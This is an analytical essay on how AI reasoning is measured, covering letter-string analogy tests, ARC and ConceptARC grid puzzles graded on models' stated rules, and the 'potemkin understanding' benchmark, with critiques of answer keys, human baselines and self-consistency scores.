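Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in a preprint with a different explanation for the shuffled alphabets. They argued that solving these puzzles requires converting letters into positions in the new alphabet by counting along a list, and language models were known to be bad at counting. On this account, counting is an auxiliary demand, something a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. Hand control is a similar demand in tests where babies may drop the toys.

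They used the alphabet that Hodel and West had introduced, which begins x y l k w b f z t n j. A typical item in this alphabet runs as follows:

1. The string x y l k becomes x y l w. What does b f z t become?
2. The letters x y l k are in positions 1 to 4, and w is in position 5. In numbers, 1 2 3 4 becomes 1 2 3 5.
3. The letters b f z t are in positions 6 to 9, so 6 7 8 9 should become 6 7 8 10.
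4. The letter in position 10 is n, so the answer is b f z n.

Webb and colleagues gave such puzzles to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Without being told to, it usually wrote a few lines to look up the positions of the letters, and its score rose to about the human level. In the preprint, it solved 70 of 120 puzzles (58%). The journal version, *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2025), reports a score of 21.7% without code. When the researchers told the version that could run code not to do so, it scored 22.5%, so the code itself must have made the difference. Letting GPT-4 reason in words before answering helped less. When asked directly how far apart two letters were in the shuffled alphabet, GPT-4 was right only 10.8% of the time.

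Lewis and Mitchell disagreed that the puzzles require counting. To reach the answer b f z n, one needs to know only that w comes straight after k and n straight after t. The founders of the domain deliberately left out position numbers, so Copycat has no information that S is the 19th letter. In Lewis and Mitchell's own checks, GPT-4 could name the next letter in an altered alphabet every time, and the previous letter almost every time.

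That can be consistent with the 10.8%, because the two checks test different abilities. Naming the letter after k requires only producing its successor when asked, while solving the puzzle requires first seeing k change to w and recognising that w is the successor. GPT-4 may have been able to do the first but not the second. The dispute is largely about whether to call that recognition counting or part of the analogy, and neither check distinguishes between them.

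Another objection is that the code turned an unfamiliar puzzle about letters into a familiar one about numbers, when the variant was meant to be unfamiliar. Webb and colleagues answered that people also solve hard problems by mapping them onto easier ones, and that the model had found this mapping for itself. This is a fair answer if the model and its code together count as the system under test. In that case, the experiment shows that GPT-4 could find the rule once it had the positions. But difficulty with counting explains, at best, the errors on shuffled alphabets, and not why GPT-4's choice between two stories depended on their order.

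### Wrong answers that follow a valid rule

In the item above, exact matching accepts only b f z n. At least two other answers follow a rule that fits the example perfectly:

- b f z w: replace the last letter with w. This is the counterpart of ijd.
- b f z t: replace every k with w. There is no k, so nothing changes. This is the counterpart of ijk.

Most people would probably rank both below b f z n. Other items are less clear. One item in the preprint changes x k l y w to x y l k w and asks for the same change to h r q a j. The answer key gives j r q a h, on the grounds that the change put the letters in alphabetical order. But the change also swapped the second and fourth letters, and doing that to h r q a j gives h a q r j. The swap is the simpler description, and somebody could prefer it without misunderstanding anything.

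Lewis and Mitchell manually examined samples of wrong answers to the simplest puzzles. About 39% of the human errors followed a valid alternative rule, compared with 22% of GPT-4's and 6% of GPT-3's. GPT-4's alternatives were all literal, like b f z w, while people also found more inventive rules. GPT-4 more often used a rule that didn't fit the example, such as adding a letter where the example had replaced one.

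Webb and colleagues did the same for GPT-4 with code and found valid alternatives in 46% of its errors (23 of 50). The figure for people was 39%, and they took the similarity as a sign that the model's mistakes had become more human. The journal version gives 38% for the model, which is closer to the human figure. The comparison is only rough, though, because the human errors came from different puzzles with different alphabets.

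Accepting these answers would change some scores a lot, raising that of GPT-4 with code from 58% to 78% in the preprint. The effect is concentrated in puzzles that involve fixing a letter that is out of place. GPT-4 with code got all 20 of these wrong according to the key, but in 16 of them it had followed a valid alternative rule. In Lewis and Mitchell's example, b f g h i becomes e f g h i. According to the key, h i r k l should then become h i j k l, but the rule "replace the first letter with e" gives e i r k l. A model may therefore score zero on these puzzles because it described the change differently, not because it can't recognise alphabetical order.

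However, the narrow answer key doesn't explain the gap between people and GPT-4 in Lewis and Mitchell's results. If the errors they sampled were typical, accepting valid alternatives would raise the human score on the simplest puzzles from 75% to about 85% and GPT-4's from 45% to about 57%, shrinking the gap from 30 points to 28. A larger share of people's errors were valid alternatives, but GPT-4 made more errors overall.

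Explanations help sort such cases, because a solver that states a rule shows which alternative it had in mind. Webb and colleagues report that GPT-4's correct answers usually came with an accurate explanation of the rule. In their printed example, the model also ran code that applied the stated rule and produced the answer. At least for the step of applying the rule, this is better evidence of faithfulness than Ines could offer for dividing by 16. How the model found the rule is still unknown.

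### Scores far above the human baseline

The GPT-4 results are now history. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five newer models 1,200 puzzles each, using the scrambled-alphabet test from Webb and colleagues. Half of the puzzles used neighbouring letters, and the harder half used steps of two. An answer had to match the key exactly. These are the percentages correct:

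| Model | Steps of one | Steps of two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (high reasoning effort) | 99.17 | 97.33 |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.50 | 85.33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.67 | 76.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.33 | 62.67 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.67 | 29.50 |

The people Webb and colleagues tested scored 51.5% on the harder half. Four of the five models scored higher, and GPT-5.4 missed only 21 of the 1,200 puzzles. GPT-5.4 no longer had the problem that stopped GPT-4, whether that problem was counting or analogy.

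Long and colleagues tested only one alphabet, which has been public since 2023 and so is no longer truly unfamiliar. Memory probably isn't the main explanation for GPT-5.4's score, because its score on the easier half rose from 89% at the lowest reasoning setting to 99% at the highest, and recall alone would not obviously benefit from more reasoning. Webb and colleagues had checked GPT-4 with a second, newly shuffled alphabet and found almost the same score. A similar check would be easy to run.

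A low score is harder to interpret. Some models again did poorly at fixing a letter that is out of place. On the harder half, Qwen3.8-27B got 3% of these puzzles right and GLM-5.3 got 7%. Long and colleagues point out that accuracy can't identify the cause. GPT-4 had scored zero on the same kind of puzzle mostly because it followed other valid rules, and some of these models may have done the same. Finding out would require reading their wrong answers. This matters little for GPT-5.4, whose score would rise by less than two points even if all of its wrong answers were defensible.

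A model can score 97% on a test where people score about half if the answer key is based on the most common human answer, because the model can give that answer more consistently than people do. Suppose that 100 people try the item above. Fifty-two answer b f z n, 20 answer b f z w, and 28 make various mistakes. The average person then scores 52%, and a solver who always gives the most common answer scores 100%.

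Soboroff dismissed "super-human" scores against human relevance labels as measurement error, but his argument applies only partly here. His answer keys contain the mistakes of the people who wrote them, whereas the letter-string key comes from explicit rules and has no careless labels. Many of the human errors are also real mistakes. Lewis and Mitchell could identify no rule behind nearly half of the wrong human answers in their sample. The human baseline also depends on who takes the test, since Webb and colleagues paid people online three dollars for a ten-minute session, while Hodel and West's students did well on similar puzzles. GPT-5.4 is therefore more reliable than those people at working out the intended rule and applying it in an unfamiliar alphabet, and its 1,179 matches out of 1,200 are strong evidence that this ability is real.

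GPT-5.4's higher score doesn't show that it is better than people at judging analogies, because exact matching combines two different reasons people lost points. Some made slips, and the model's higher score on those items reflects greater accuracy. Others swapped two letters instead of sorting them, in which case the higher score shows only that the model's choice of rule is closer to the test designers'.

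The benchmark also leaves out the puzzles that interested Hofstadter most. For xyz, an evaluator would have to mark wyz wrong if the answer key listed the majority's xya, or mark most people wrong if it listed wyz. Neither score would measure how well a solver can tell a good analogy from a dull one. Evaluators could come closer to measuring this by showing people pairs of answers and asking which is better, as Hofstadter's ranking did informally. They could also ask each solver for its rule, as Mitchell's group later did with grid puzzles.

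## Stated rules in grid puzzles

The grid puzzles come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each ARC task shows a few demonstrations, which are pairs of coloured grids in which the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new test grid. Grids have up to 30 × 30 cells and ten colours, and an answer counts only if every cell is right. Chollet wanted the tasks to require only knowledge that people are born with or learn very early: that the world divides into objects, how to compare small quantities, and some basic geometry. In 2024 an early version of OpenAI's model o3 solved 88% of a set of 100 tasks at its higher effort setting, which Chollet called "a genuine breakthrough".

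In *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) had already objected that solving one counting task doesn't show that a solver can count, because another strategy may happen to work there. They chose 16 concepts, such as counting, sameness, and inside versus outside, and wrote ten tasks for each. One sameness task requires keeping only the shapes that match, while another requires keeping only the lines with the same orientation. Every task has three test grids, for a total of 30 per concept and 480 overall. Later work often counts each test grid as a separate task, and the figures below do too. They wrote the tasks by hand from their "own intuitions about human core concepts" and kept them easy for people. The reference answer is therefore what the designer intended, as it was for Webb's letter strings.

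### Grading the rule as well as the grid

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested the reasoning models o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on the 480 tasks. Each model had to return the output grid and a rule in words. The models received the grids as images or as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour. For comparison, the team, which included Moskvichev and Mitchell, used unpublished answers from the people in the 2023 study, who had seen pictures.

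The team gave each rule one of three labels:

- Correct-intended: the rule fits the demonstrations and captures the abstraction that the designers had in mind.
- Correct-unintended: the rule fits the demonstrations but relies on some other pattern.
- Incorrect: the rule doesn't fit the demonstrations.

The test grid plays no part in these labels, so a correct-unintended rule can produce a wrong answer and an incorrect rule can produce a right one. In one task, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects:

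| Solver | Stated rule, shortened | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Remove the top object and the bottom object | Correct-intended |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Remove the topmost and bottommost coloured regions | Correct-intended |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Sort the shapes by size, then by colour number, and remove the first two | Correct-unintended |
| o3 | Remove every shape of the smallest size | Incorrect |

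A made-up example shows how the rules can give different results. Suppose a demonstration has four bars of equal size, which are blue, grey, green and red from top to bottom, and the output keeps only the grey and green bars. In the text version, the four colours are the digits 1, 5, 3 and 2. The person's rule and Claude's rule correctly remove blue and red. Gemini's rule also removes blue and red, because the sizes tie and those colours have the two lowest digits. Under o3's rule, all four bars count as the smallest and are removed, which contradicts the demonstration.

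If the bars in the test grid are magenta (6), blue (1), green (3) and red (2), removing the top and bottom bars leaves blue and green, but Gemini's rule removes blue and red and leaves magenta and green. In the real task, too, Gemini's rule fitted the demonstrations, but its output grid was wrong. The digits are an arbitrary code, and their order has nothing to do with the rule the designers intended.

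Unintended rules can also give the right grid. In another task, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the values that occur least often, sort them and return the second smallest. For the row 2 5 7, this gives the middle value, 5, but only because the digits happen to be in order.

### Right grids with the wrong rule, and the reverse

With text input, o3 produced the right grid for 77.1% of the tasks, against 73% for people on their first attempt. Gemini reached 66.0% and Claude 60.2%, although Claude's score rises to 72.5% if grids in the wrong format count. The main analysis of rules used runs in which the models could also write and run Python code, where o3 scored 75.6%. These are the labels of the rules that came with correct grids, in per cent:

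| Solver | Correct-intended | Correct-unintended | Incorrect | Not classifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
| People | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 18.8 |

About 27% of o3's correct grids were based on unintended or incorrect rules, compared with about 7% of people's. o3 did slightly better than people when judged on the grids alone.

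With images, the models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid. Even with code, o3 stated the rule for 40.0% of the tasks but got only 29.2% of the grids right. Gemini stated the rule for 23.5% and got 5.8% of the grids right, and Claude stated it for 14.4% and got 6.9% right. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place. They resemble Firestone's babies, who expect objects to fall but can't hold on to their toys. Beger and colleagues conclude that accuracy overestimates the models' competence with text and underestimates it with images.

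A model could state one rule and use another, so the team also compared each rule with its grid. The grid followed the rule in over 90% of the cases they examined, whether or not the grid was correct. Ines would pass this check, because dividing by 16 does turn 16/64 into 1/4. The wrong grids are better evidence of faithfulness, since a rule that accounts for an odd mistake is less likely to have been made up afterwards. With images, the team must have allowed for errors in perception, because they judged that o3's grids followed its rules 97% of the time, yet for about a fifth of the tasks o3 stated the intended rule and drew the wrong grid.

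The labels depend on human judgement, since nobody knows how to assign them mechanically. Four annotators independently labelled 192 rules and agreed 84.8% of the time on average, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.70. Random disagreement at that level could hardly produce a gap between 7% and 27%, but graders could have produced one by systematically treating human and machine rules differently. The two kinds of rule are probably easy to tell apart, because the models wrote much more about cells, rows and values, while people wrote more about objects and shapes.

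### How far the comparison with people holds

Roughly 19% of the human rules behind correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of these had been unintended or incorrect, which is unlikely, the human figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. Excluding them gives about 9%, so the gap between humans and o3 on correct grids is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

The wrong grids are a bigger problem. The 2023 study asked people for a rule only after they had solved the task, so the rules that the other 27% had in mind are unknown. Over all 480 tasks, right and wrong, o3 stated the intended rule about 57% of the time. The figure for people is somewhere between 54% (74% of the 73% who answered correctly) and about 95%, depending on the rules that were not collected or could not be classified. The data therefore support a claim about why people and models succeed,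 but not about how often each finds the intended rule. Beger and colleagues acknowledge both gaps and leave them to future human studies.

People also couldn't have used Gemini's shortcut, because they saw coloured bars and not the digits that stood for the colours. If they had been given rows of digits, they might have sorted them too. The team replies that nobody has tested this and that they were disputing a different claim, that high scores on this text encoding prove humanlike abstraction. The models' stated rules show that high scores don't prove this. That is a good reply to those who made the claim, but it doesn't establish that the models abstract less well than people do under equal conditions.

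Among the model rules that fitted the demonstrations, about 30% were unintended with text input and 27% with image input. The digits therefore can't fully explain the unintended rules, although a model that runs code on an image may first turn it back into numbers.

In a preliminary experiment, the team replaced the ten digits with symbols such as ! and ?. The accuracy of a newer model, GPT-5.2, fell from about 79% to 65% on the original ARC tasks and from about 23% to 15% on a harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. The team suspects that training on ARC tasks has made such models dependent on the usual digits. The symbols may also be harder to read. Keeping the digits but assigning them to different colours would distinguish the two explanations, because it would remove any accidental order while keeping the format familiar.

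### A missing concept or a different preference?

Beger and colleagues describe unintended rules as a mismatch with humanlike abstraction, not as wrong. They accept that unhumanlike reasoning can be an advantage, for example in finding new patterns in protein sequences, but they worry that models which miss the intended concepts will generalise badly and give explanations that people can't follow.

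The results for o3 with text and code seem to bear out the worry about generalising. Converted into counts, its published percentages give roughly the following:

| Label of o3's rule | Number of rules | Right grid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct-intended | 275 | 96% |
| Correct-unintended | 137 | 55% |
| Incorrect | 65 | 35% |

Unintended rules that fitted every demonstration failed on the test grid almost half the time. But the designers made the test grids with the intended rule, so any other rule was bound to fail when it produced a different grid. If the demonstrations allow both rules, it is unclear what makes the designer's the right one.

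ARC uses a simplicity principle to choose among the rules that fit, preferring simple combinations of basic human concepts. For example, "remove the top and bottom objects" is simpler than a sort with a tie-break. But simplicity depends on what the solver starts with. A person who sees a picture recognises the objects immediately, while a model that receives rows of digits has to assemble the objects first but can compare numbers directly. Still, some of o3's rules are hard to defend on any measure of simplicity. One was to find the most common colour, delete it, then search each row, followed by each column, for the shortest repeating block.

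The designers' rules are at least not eccentric. For 476 of the 480 tasks, at least one person stated the intended rule.

There is some evidence that the models often have the concept and pick another rule anyway. When the team ran 48 tasks three times, the share of each label hardly changed, but an individual task kept the same label in all three runs only about 55% of the time. Over its four text settings, o3 stated the intended rule at least once for 86% of the tasks, compared with 57% in a single setting. A solver that lacked the concept of "top" wouldn't come up with it on the next attempt. (A lucky guess is possible, but not on that scale.)

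More test grids of the same kind won't necessarily expose an unintended rule. In a task about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape as the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box. This rule works for the demonstrations and all three test grids. An evaluator would need a new grid on which a different shape fills the smallest share of its box. The model's answer on that grid would show whether it follows its stated rule, which is a question of faithfulness.

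The evaluator could instead test whether the model lacks the intended concept by adding a demonstration that contradicts the unintended rule. If the model then switches to the intended rule, it had the concept available but had chosen another rule. If it adds an exception to its old rule, or finds another rule that fits by coincidence, the concept is more likely to be missing. A teacher could test Mara similarly by telling her that 36/64 is 9/16 and asking her to explain both fractions. Beger and colleagues didn't run this test, so their labels show which rule a model offered but not which others it could have found.

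### Newer models and later versions of ARC

The three models date from 2025, and more recent studies have tested newer ones in different ways. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates tasks for the same 16 concepts. They made 1,600 new tasks with ten test grids each and tested open-weight models on them. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the tasks but all ten in only 23%.

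If a model either had the right rule for a task or didn't, and always applied it correctly, both figures would be 63%. If it had the same independent chance of solving each grid, it would solve all ten in about 1% of the tasks. The actual result lies between the two, which suggests that the models used rules that cover only some cases, or applied the right rules carelessly. The study scored only the grids, so its results can't distinguish these explanations. Results from a small model trained from scratch suggest that the number of demonstrations is part of the problem. With three per task, it fully solved 2% of the tasks; with 24, it solved 58%, more than any of the large models, which saw three.

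Mondorf and colleagues also looked at how Qwen3.5-27B represents tasks internally. They compared each task's distance from a task that shares its operation, such as recolouring or moving, with its distance from a task that doesn't. At the most informative layer, the task with the shared operation was closer 73% of the time, against 50% by chance. When they matched tasks by the designers' concepts instead, such as "inside and outside", the figure was 65%. The model seems to group the puzzles more by what happens to the objects than by these concepts. This fits the view that its abstractions are real but differ from the designers', though the study didn't show that the model relies on them when it solves a task.

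A system that states a rule should also be able to use it in more than one way. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, asked five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, to use the rule of each original ARC training task in five exercises. The models had to write the rule as a program, judge whether new pairs of grids follow it, invent a pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to an input. They solved 63–89% of the ordinary test grids but passed all five exercises on only 21–58% of the tasks. Part of that drop comes from requiring success on all five, since a solver with an independent 85% chance on each exercise would pass them all only 44% of the time.

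The programs help show whether a model's wrong answers came from an alternative rule. Sometimes a model's program passed all of a task's examples, but the model got another exercise wrong. On the ARC tasks, the wrong answer matched the model's own program in 21% of these cases. In those cases, the model had apparently been consistent in following a rule that fits the examples but differs from the reference. In the other 79%, the answer contradicted the model's program, so an alternative reading of the puzzle does not explain the error.

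Even the reference programs can differ. In one ARC task, each row of a 3 × 3 grid has a single grey cell, and its position determines the colour of the whole row. One research project kept its new examples to that size, while another extended the rule to wider grids by dividing each row into three regions. Both versions fit the demonstrations, and nothing in the puzzle shows which is right for a wide grid. When Beger, Yi and Mitchell tested the models' programs on the broader kind of example, accuracy fell to about 3%, which reflects the choice of reference more than the models themselves.

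Scores on the newer versions of ARC have risen steeply. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the top score in the yearly ARC-AGI-2 competition rose from 24% to 91% in a year. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system that scored 87% on the public leaderboard. Several agents in the system independently write programs for the hidden transformation and test them. A program is an exact statement of a rule, and when its output is the answer, the explanation must be faithful. The rule can still be unintended, since a program that sorts bars by colour number would pass the same demonstrations.

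ARC-AGI-3 replaces the fixed puzzles with small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. Scores depend heavily on the set-up. According to EconoTimes (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with a different arrangement. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's mechanism as a program, compare its predictions with what happened, and revise it. The ground truth here is the game's behaviour rather than anyone's intention. Each move can serve as the extra demonstration that a fixed puzzle lacks, and a rule that fitted the first few screens by coincidence can fail on a later one.

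## Defining a concept and using it

In the grid puzzles, a model had to work out a rule before stating it. Textbooks define terms such as "haiku" and "Nash equilibrium", so a model may be able to state those definitions from memory. Teachers often take a good definition as a sign that a pupil understands the concept. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, 2025) examines whether evaluators can draw the same conclusion about a language model.

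The main example from Mancoridis and colleagues is the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. OpenAI's GPT-4o explained the scheme correctly. They then gave it a four-line poem missing the last word of the third line. The first line ended in "out", the second in "frost" and the fourth in "lost", so the missing word had to rhyme with "out". GPT-4o supplied "soft". When asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly answered no. They call such failures "potemkins", after the fake villages that the Russian minister Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

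### Why a short exam works for people

A few exam questions usually seem enough to test whether a pupil understands what a haiku is, even though nobody can check the pupil's verdict on every possible poem. Mancoridis and colleagues explain this with a small formal model. Let $X$ be the set of all strings relevant to a concept, such as possible poems or definitions. An interpretation is a function $f: X \to \{0,1\}$ that marks each string as invalid (0) or valid (1). One interpretation, $f^*$, is correct. The set $F_h$ contains every interpretation that a human might have. Mancoridis and colleagues assume that this set is small, because people misunderstand concepts in predictable ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

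A keystone set $S \subseteq X$ is a minimal set of strings for which

$$f \in F_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \ \text{for all } x \in S \quad \Rightarrow \quad f = f^*.$$

A person who judges all of these strings correctly must therefore have the correct interpretation. Suppose, for example, that people only ever have the first three of these interpretations of "haiku":

| Poem | 5-7-5 (correct) | 5-8-5 | Any three lines | 5-7-5, but never about cats |
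|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-7-5, about rain | valid | invalid | valid | valid |
| 5-7-5, about a cat | valid | invalid | valid | invalid |
| 5-8-5, about rain | invalid | valid | valid | invalid |

The third poem is a keystone set by itself, since only people with the correct interpretation reject it. A model with the fourth interpretation would also reject it and pass the exam, but would then wrongly reject the poem about a cat. This is potemkin understanding, because $f$ agrees with $f^*$ on a keystone set but $f \neq f^*$.

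Let $F_l$ be the set of interpretations that language models might have. An exam built from keystones is valid for models if $F_l = F_h$, that is, if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. This condition is stricter than necessary, because an exam would also work if it happened to catch the misunderstandings peculiar to models. But somebody would have to find out what those are, and they can't do that from a high exam score.

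The formal model doesn't identify the keystones of any real concept, so Mancoridis and colleagues chose the definition as the keystone. They did so because they trust that a person who can clearly define a haiku understands haikus. Much of the later criticism concerns this choice.

### The benchmark and its labels

The study tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Qwen2-VL, Llama 3.3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. The 32 concepts were 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. Each model defined each concept and then had to use it in three ways. It judged whether examples were instances of the concept, generated an instance that met extra constraints, and edited a text so that it became, or stopped being, an instance.

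The researchers graded all the definitions themselves. The other reference answers came from several places:

| Task | Literary techniques | Game theory | Psychological biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Examples from the researchers and from poetry competitions | Examples by economics PhD students | Posts from an online forum, labelled by psychologists |
| Generate | Graded by the researchers | Graded by a program | Graded by psychologists |
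| Edit | Graded by the researchers | Graded by a program | Graded by psychologists |

They report 3,159 labelled items, although the counts they list for the four tasks add up to 3,269.

The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The "potemkin rate" is based on how often a model gets questions wrong about concepts that it has defined correctly. It was 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. (The conference version prints 0.44 for classifying, but the seven models in its own table average 0.55.)

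The classification figure is twice the actual error rate, so that guessing between "yes" and "no", which is wrong half the time, scores 1. The models therefore misclassified about 27% of the examples, far fewer than guessing would.

According to the caption, only the classification column was scaled, so at least one critic was mistaken in halving all three columns to recover the error rates. The detailed results confirm this. In game theory, Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL have a generation rate of 1.00 with a standard error of zero, which means every example they produced was wrong. If that rate had been doubled, half of the examples would have been right and the standard error would not be zero.

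Averaging the published rates over the seven models, with the doubling removed, gives these error rates for each domain:

| Domain | Classify | Generate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

The overall figures hide these differences. The editing test covers three domains, but 630 of its 791 items are from game theory. The 71% for generating game-theory examples may also reflect the prompts' constraints as much as the concepts. For example, a model could understand Pareto optimality but miscount when asked for a 3 × 3 table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (those in which no player could do better without another doing worse). Some versions of this prompt also require all the numbers to be different.

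One constraint, read literally, is impossible to meet. It requires a symmetric game in which no number appears twice across both players' payoffs, but players in a symmetric game always receive the same payoff when they choose the same action. This flaw could have affected at most seven of the 224 generated examples, though it shows how a faulty probe can make a system appear to lack a concept.

### A model as its own examiner

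Labels like these are expensive, and for many concepts people would disagree about them. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore also tried checking whether the model agrees with itself, instead of comparing its answers to a reference. A model that contradicts itself must be wrong at least once, as GPT-4 was in the story test, where its choice depended on the order of the stories.

In the simpler version, nine models each wrote five true and five false examples of every concept. In a separate query, each model judged whether its own examples were genuine. The models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time, which gives an average "incoherence" score of 0.22 because the score is again double the rate. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.03 and GPT-4o scored 0.64.

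A model can get a low score on this test and still be wrong, because the test only checks whether the model contradicts itself. Someone who believes haikus follow a 5-8-5 pattern would write them that way and consistently approve them. Qwen2-VL got every constrained game-theory example wrong, yet contradicted itself on only 3% of the game-theory examples in this test. The two tasks differ, so the model may not have a consistent misunderstanding, but the score couldn't detect one if it did.

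The second version needs a reference answer only for its first question:

1. The model answers a question from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. If it is right, the test continues.
2. The model writes five more questions about the same concept.
3. It answers each one, then rewrites the answer to include a subtle error.
4. In separate queries, it grades both versions. It should accept the first and reject the second.

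The score is twice the share of unexpected grades. It averaged 0.62, which Mancoridis and colleagues call a lower bound on the potemkin rate. They argue that every unexpected grade comes from a misunderstanding in either the answer or the grading, and that the method misses cases where a model approves its own wrong answer.

This argument supports a bound of 31%, the figure before doubling, on the chance that something goes wrong somewhere in the procedure. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, grades 90% of answers correctly and always inserts an error when told to. If its mistakes are independent, it will reject 18% of the answers it gives without being told to insert an error (9% that are right and 9% that are wrong). It will accept 10% of the answers with inserted errors. The average of the two rates is 14%, and doubling it gives a supposed lower bound of 28%, although the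 model gets only 10% of the questions wrong.

Their own illustration contains such a case. A model wrote a question about how two people are related if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. It answered that they are third cousins, then marked this as incorrect. The answer is right, because their great-grandfathers were brothers, which makes their grandparents first cousins and their parents second cousins. The model used the concept correctly and failed only at grading.

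The instructions may have produced further disagreements, because the model was to accept an answer only if it was "completely correct", including the reasoning. A strict grader could therefore reject a good answer over a detail. A question that the model wrote badly might also have two defensible answers. By contrast, a grader that accepted everything would get half of the grades wrong and score 1. Leniency of this kind may explain why o3-mini scored 0.03 for incoherence but 0.66 here, since noticing a subtle planted error is harder than recognising an example of a concept. Separate scores for the honest and the spoiled answers would help to show whether it does.

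Another weakness of self-consistency as a substitute for reference answers is that developers can train for it. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) reports that even leading models may give an answer a high probability and then judge it incorrect, and presents a method for training the probabilities and judgments to match. The method also trains for correctness, and the models' answers improved. But a model could become equally consistent by learning to approve its mistakes, so agreement is weaker evidence of understanding after such training.

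### Would people do better?

Mancoridis and colleagues did not test people on the benchmark. They say that humans who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes, and support this with selected examples. In one, GPT-4o correctly stated that any two sides of a triangle must add up to more than the third. It then failed to name a possible length for the third side of a triangle with sides of 7 and 2, although any number between 5 and 9 is correct. Most people who can state the theorem could probably answer this question. It is much less obvious that people who can define a mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium could construct a game that has one with prescribed probabilities.

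Students also memorise definitions that they can't apply. If this is common, a definition is not a keystone for people either, and a model that can define a concept but not use it is failing as people do. The formal framework would still be sound, but the benchmark would not measure what it defines.

Psychologists have studied a related human failing, the illusion of explanatory depth, since experiments by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil in 2002. In the procedure described in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper or a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question about each mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain. Participants overestimated their understanding more for mechanisms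 than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Meyers et al. (2023) found in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* that explaining an unrelated phenomenon can also expose the illusion.

These experiments show that people's confidence is a poor guide to their understanding, but they don't supply the missing baseline. The participants overrated explanations they had not yet given, whereas the models gave good definitions and then failed to use them. People's everyday knowledge of zippers is almost the reverse of a potemkin, because they can use a zipper without trouble but can't explain how it works. A proper baseline would require giving the models' tasks to people who had defined the concept correctly.

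The labels for the psychological biases are another weak point. The researchers took 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and hired psychologists through a freelancing site to decide whether each post showed each of two biases. In one post, a man worries because his girlfriend is secretive about her phone, and the psychologists had to decide whether he showed "naive cynicism". Three psychologists labelled each case and the majority decided, but the researchers don't report how often the three agreed. The 560 classifications in this domain were scored against only 80 labels, so one doubtful label affects the scores of all seven models. For the generated examples, the paper refers to a majority of experts, but the numbers in its appendix imply that most responses had only one rater.

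Doubtful labels can't explain the main result, though. Excluding the psychological biases would lower the classification rate only from 0.55 to about 0.49, and a program graded most of the edits.

The lack of a human baseline mainly weakens the claim that these failures are unlike human ones. Even without one, the results show that an evaluator who inferred a model's ability from its correct definition would often have been wrong, because these models defined 94% of the concepts correctly but made mistakes in 27–40% of the tasks that used them.

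Mancoridis and colleagues go further and conclude that their results invalidate existing benchmarks as measures of understanding. But on most exams, most questions ask for more than a definition, so the failure of definitions as keystones doesn't show that whole exams fail. The team did test larger keystone sets, which required a correct definition and up to four correct classifications. The chance that a model then answered ten further questions all correctly rose from 0.19 to 0.40, which they call a modest gain. Ten out of ten is a demanding standard, however. A model with an independent 85% chance of answering each question correctly would meet it only 20% of the time, and one with a 91% chance about 39%.

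### One interpretation or several?

The formal model also treats slips as misunderstandings. Since $f$ is a fixed function, a single wrong verdict makes it different from $f^*$, so Tom's careless division would count as a misunderstanding of fractions. Leyton-Brown and Shoham's definition avoids this by requiring only a passing grade. One could reply that errors in 40% of tasks are too frequent to be occasional slips, but they could still come from difficulty with something other than the concept, such as counting syllables or keeping payoffs distinct.

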